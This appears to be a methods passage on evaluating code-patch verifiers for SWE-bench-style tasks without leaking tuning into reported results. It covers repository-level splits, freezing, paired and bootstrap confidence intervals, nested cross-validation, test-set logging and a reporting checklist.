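Suppose a developer has 1,000 issues from 40 repositories and wants to release a verifier for use on other repositories. The following procedure keeps tuning apart from the reported result.

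1. **Write down the plan.** The developer names the main measure, such as Best@8, and the baseline, such as the same model before tuning.
2. **Split by repository.** Twenty repositories with 500 issues go to training, eight with 200 issues to validation, and twelve with 300 issues to testing. Copies of the same project stay together. Repositories differ greatly in size (pandas supplies nearly a third of SWE-Gym), so the developer balances the sets by size before anyone reads the issues.
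3. **Collect the patches.** The policy writes eight patches for each issue. The developer labels and stores them, and keeps the test labels where the tuning code can't read them.
4. **Tune.** The developer trains candidate verifiers on the 500 training issues.
5. **Choose.** The 200 validation issues decide everything else, including the data mixture, length limit, checkpoint, prompt, weights and threshold.
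6. **Freeze.** The developer saves the model's parameters, the prompts, the threshold, the rule for breaking ties and the scoring code, along with the exact version of any outside model that the verifier calls.
7. **Test once.** The frozen verifier and the baseline score the 300 test issues, and the developer publishes the result whatever it is.
8. **Run an external suite.** The same frozen verifier scores issues that someone else collected, such as SWE-bench Verified or a set newer than every training cutoff. The developer changes nothing beforehand, including the threshold.

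If the developer changes the verifier because the result in step 7 is disappointing, the 300 test issues become validation issues, and the next version needs a new test set. A bug in the scoring code is a good reason to rerun the test, but the developer should publish both results and explain the correction.

Before release, the developer may want to retrain the verifier on all 1,000 issues with the same settings. The retrained verifier will probably be a little better, but the published score was measured on the version before retraining.

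### Paired comparisons and honest intervals

The tuned verifier and its baseline should choose among the same patches, because only issues that one gets right and the other gets wrong show which is better. Jiang and colleagues report that, in 1,270 test cases, VeruSteer succeeded in 12 where the default rule failed and failed in three where the default rule succeeded, raising the number of verified programs from 185 to 194.

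If the two results came from separate samples, the gain of 0.71 points would have a standard error of 1.4 points, and nobody could distinguish it from zero. With *b* cases gained and *c* lost out of *n*, the standard error of a paired gain is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(15 − 81/1,270) / 1,270 = 0.0030, or 0.30 points.

The gain is then about 2.3 standard errors. This estimate still treats the 1,270 cases as independent, though a single task can supply up to eight of them (four starting programs times two repair systems). A confidence interval for VeruSteer should therefore be computed by resampling whole tasks.

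For a verifier tested on new repositories, the confidence interval should come from resampling whole repositories, usually with the bootstrap. In the protocol above, a program would draw 12 test repositories at random with replacement, so some could appear more than once and others not at all. It would compute the gain over all the issues in the drawn repositories, repeat this 10,000 times, and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If the verifier will be used only in familiar repositories, the program can resample issues instead, but it must keep all the patches for an issue together.

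With only 12 repositories, the bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow, so a formula based on the differences between repositories is safer. Suppose each test repository has 25 issues, and the tuned verifier gains 36 issues and loses 15, for a net gain of 21 of 300 issues, or 7 points. Suppose the net gains by repository are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1 and −2 issues.

| What the interval treats as independent | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
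|---|---|---|
| Issues | 2.3 points | 2.4 to 11.6 points |
| Repositories | 2.8 points | 0.9 to 13.1 points |

The second interval multiplies the standard error by 2.20 instead of 1.96 because 12 repositories give only a rough estimate of how much the gain varies. The tuned verifier still appears better than the baseline, but the evidence is weaker than you would expect from 300 issues.

### Nested cross-validation for small sets

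With 200 issues from ten repositories, a three-way split would leave too few repositories in each set. Nested cross-validation lets every repository serve in a test while keeping the choice of settings separate. Suppose the developer wants to compare six settings:

1. Divide the ten repositories into five groups of two, and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other eight repositories into four groups. Train each setting on three of these groups and score it on the fourth, until each group has served once. This takes 6 × 4 = 24 training runs.
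3. Pick the setting with the best average, retrain it on all eight repositories, and test it on the two set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other four groups set aside, and combine the five test results.

The whole procedure takes 5 × (24 + 1) = 125 training runs. Ordinary cross-validation with five groups would take 30, but the winning setting's score would be inflated because the same scores are used to choose it. Comparing thresholds and weights takes much less compute than comparing training settings, since it can reuse stored scores from a single trained model.

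The five rounds may pick different settings, so the combined result measures the procedure for building a verifier rather than any single verifier. To build a verifier for release, the developer repeats the selection on all ten repositories. The developer doesn't test this final verifier separately, but builds it with the tested procedure and more training data.

The method protects only against choices repeated in every round. If a developer reads failures from all ten repositories and rewrites the prompt, every test group has influenced the prompt, and splitting the data again cannot undo that. To avoid this, the developer would have to write the prompt beforehand from other issues, or have a program write it separately in each round.

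### Keeping a record of the test set

The developer should log every look at the test set, recording the date, the version, what the person saw and what changed afterwards. Reading a few failed issues or checking a public leaderboard counts as a look. Mohsin and colleagues disclosed that they had studied all 500 benchmark issues before designing their method, a kind of look that usually goes unrecorded.

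The log should include training curves. Xu and colleagues plot their policy's accuracy on SWE-bench Verified throughout reinforcement learning, and say they stopped before 300 steps because further improvements had become marginal. They don't say whether they judged this from the training reward or from the benchmark, which a log would show. If they used the benchmark, they chose the checkpoint partly by its benchmark score.

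A private test set removes most of the developers' opportunities to look at the test data. An outside group keeps the issues, runs the frozen verifier on them and returns a few numbers. However, nobody else can check the labels, and test suites often mislabel patches, so the group should publish the results of an audit or release the issues once it retires them. It also has to run the verifier on its own machines or under an agreement that keeps the issues out of anyone's training data.

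Refreshed test sets, such as the one by Badertdinov and colleagues, replace issues before developers can tune to them. The new issues may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the same baseline has to be rerun on each edition.

### Objections

There are usually enough labeled issues to keep some out of training for validation. SWE-Gym has 2,438 issues, so a validation set of 200 would use 8% of them. It also includes 230 easier tasks that Pan and colleagues recommend for quick prototyping. Shum and colleagues found that training data beyond 25,000 attempts added little to Best@K.

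The objection is stronger for repositories. SWE-Gym has only 11, and setting aside pandas alone would remove nearly a third of its issues. Nested cross-validation helps when there are so few repositories, but collecting issues from more of them is better. SWE-RM's training data already covered about 170 repositories, enough to set aside 20 or 30.

Another objection is the money and time required. Pan and colleagues put the cost of an attempt with a leading model at $1 or more in 2024, so eight attempts at each of the 500 validation and test issues would have cost at least $4,000. Xu and colleagues measured an average of 56 seconds per test run. At that rate, labelling the 4,000 patches would take about 62 hours on one machine.

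The developer pays for the patches only once, because every version of the verifier can score the same stored patches. Raghavendra and colleagues report that writing a checklist costs about $0.245 per issue and grading a patch against it costs about $0.003. At those prices, testing a new checklist writer on 200 validation issues with eight patches each would cost about $54, and testing a new grader on the existing checklists would cost about $5. Jiang and colleagues stored the outcome of every repair option in advance, so they could compare ways of choosing among the options without any new calls to a language model. Verifiers used as rewards can't be fully tested on stored patches, because each version changes what the policy writes. The developer can still use stored patches to pick the best two or three verifiers and train policies with only those.

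A third objection is that results on a new test set can't be compared with earlier papers, almost all of which report results on SWE-bench Verified. But comparisons between those papers are already limited, because their systems use different policies and choose among different numbers of attempts. Pan and colleagues' verifier raised the share of issues resolved from 20.6% with a single attempt to 32.0% by choosing among 16, a gain of 11.4 points. Jain and colleagues' hybrid chose among 26 attempts and raised it from 34.4% to 51.0%, a gain of 16.6 points. SWE-RM, with its weaker policy, chose among 32 and raised it from 51.6% to 62.0%, a gain of 10.4 points. SWE-RM therefore had the highest final score of the three but the smallest gain from choosing.

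A developer can instead run the earlier verifiers on the new test set's patches, as Shum and colleagues did on SWE-bench Verified. The protocol also keeps SWE-bench Verified as an external suite, so developers can still report the familiar score. Developers who follow the protocol may still look a few points worse than a competitor who tuned on the benchmark, which is a reason for leaderboard maintainers to ask entrants how they chose their settings.

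### A reporting checklist

A paper about a tuned verifier should state:

- the repositories, issue dates and patch generators in the training, validation and test sets, and any overlap between them
- the data behind each design choice, including choices taken from earlier papers
- the number of versions compared on each set, including unpublished ones
- every look at the test set, and what changed afterwards
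- the exact version that took the test, with its prompts, threshold and tie-breaking rule
- the results of random choice, perfect choice and the untuned baseline on the same patches
- the number of issues gained and lost against the baseline, with an interval that resamples whole repositories
- the source of the labels and an estimate of how often they are wrong
- the result on an external suite, with no changes to the verifier
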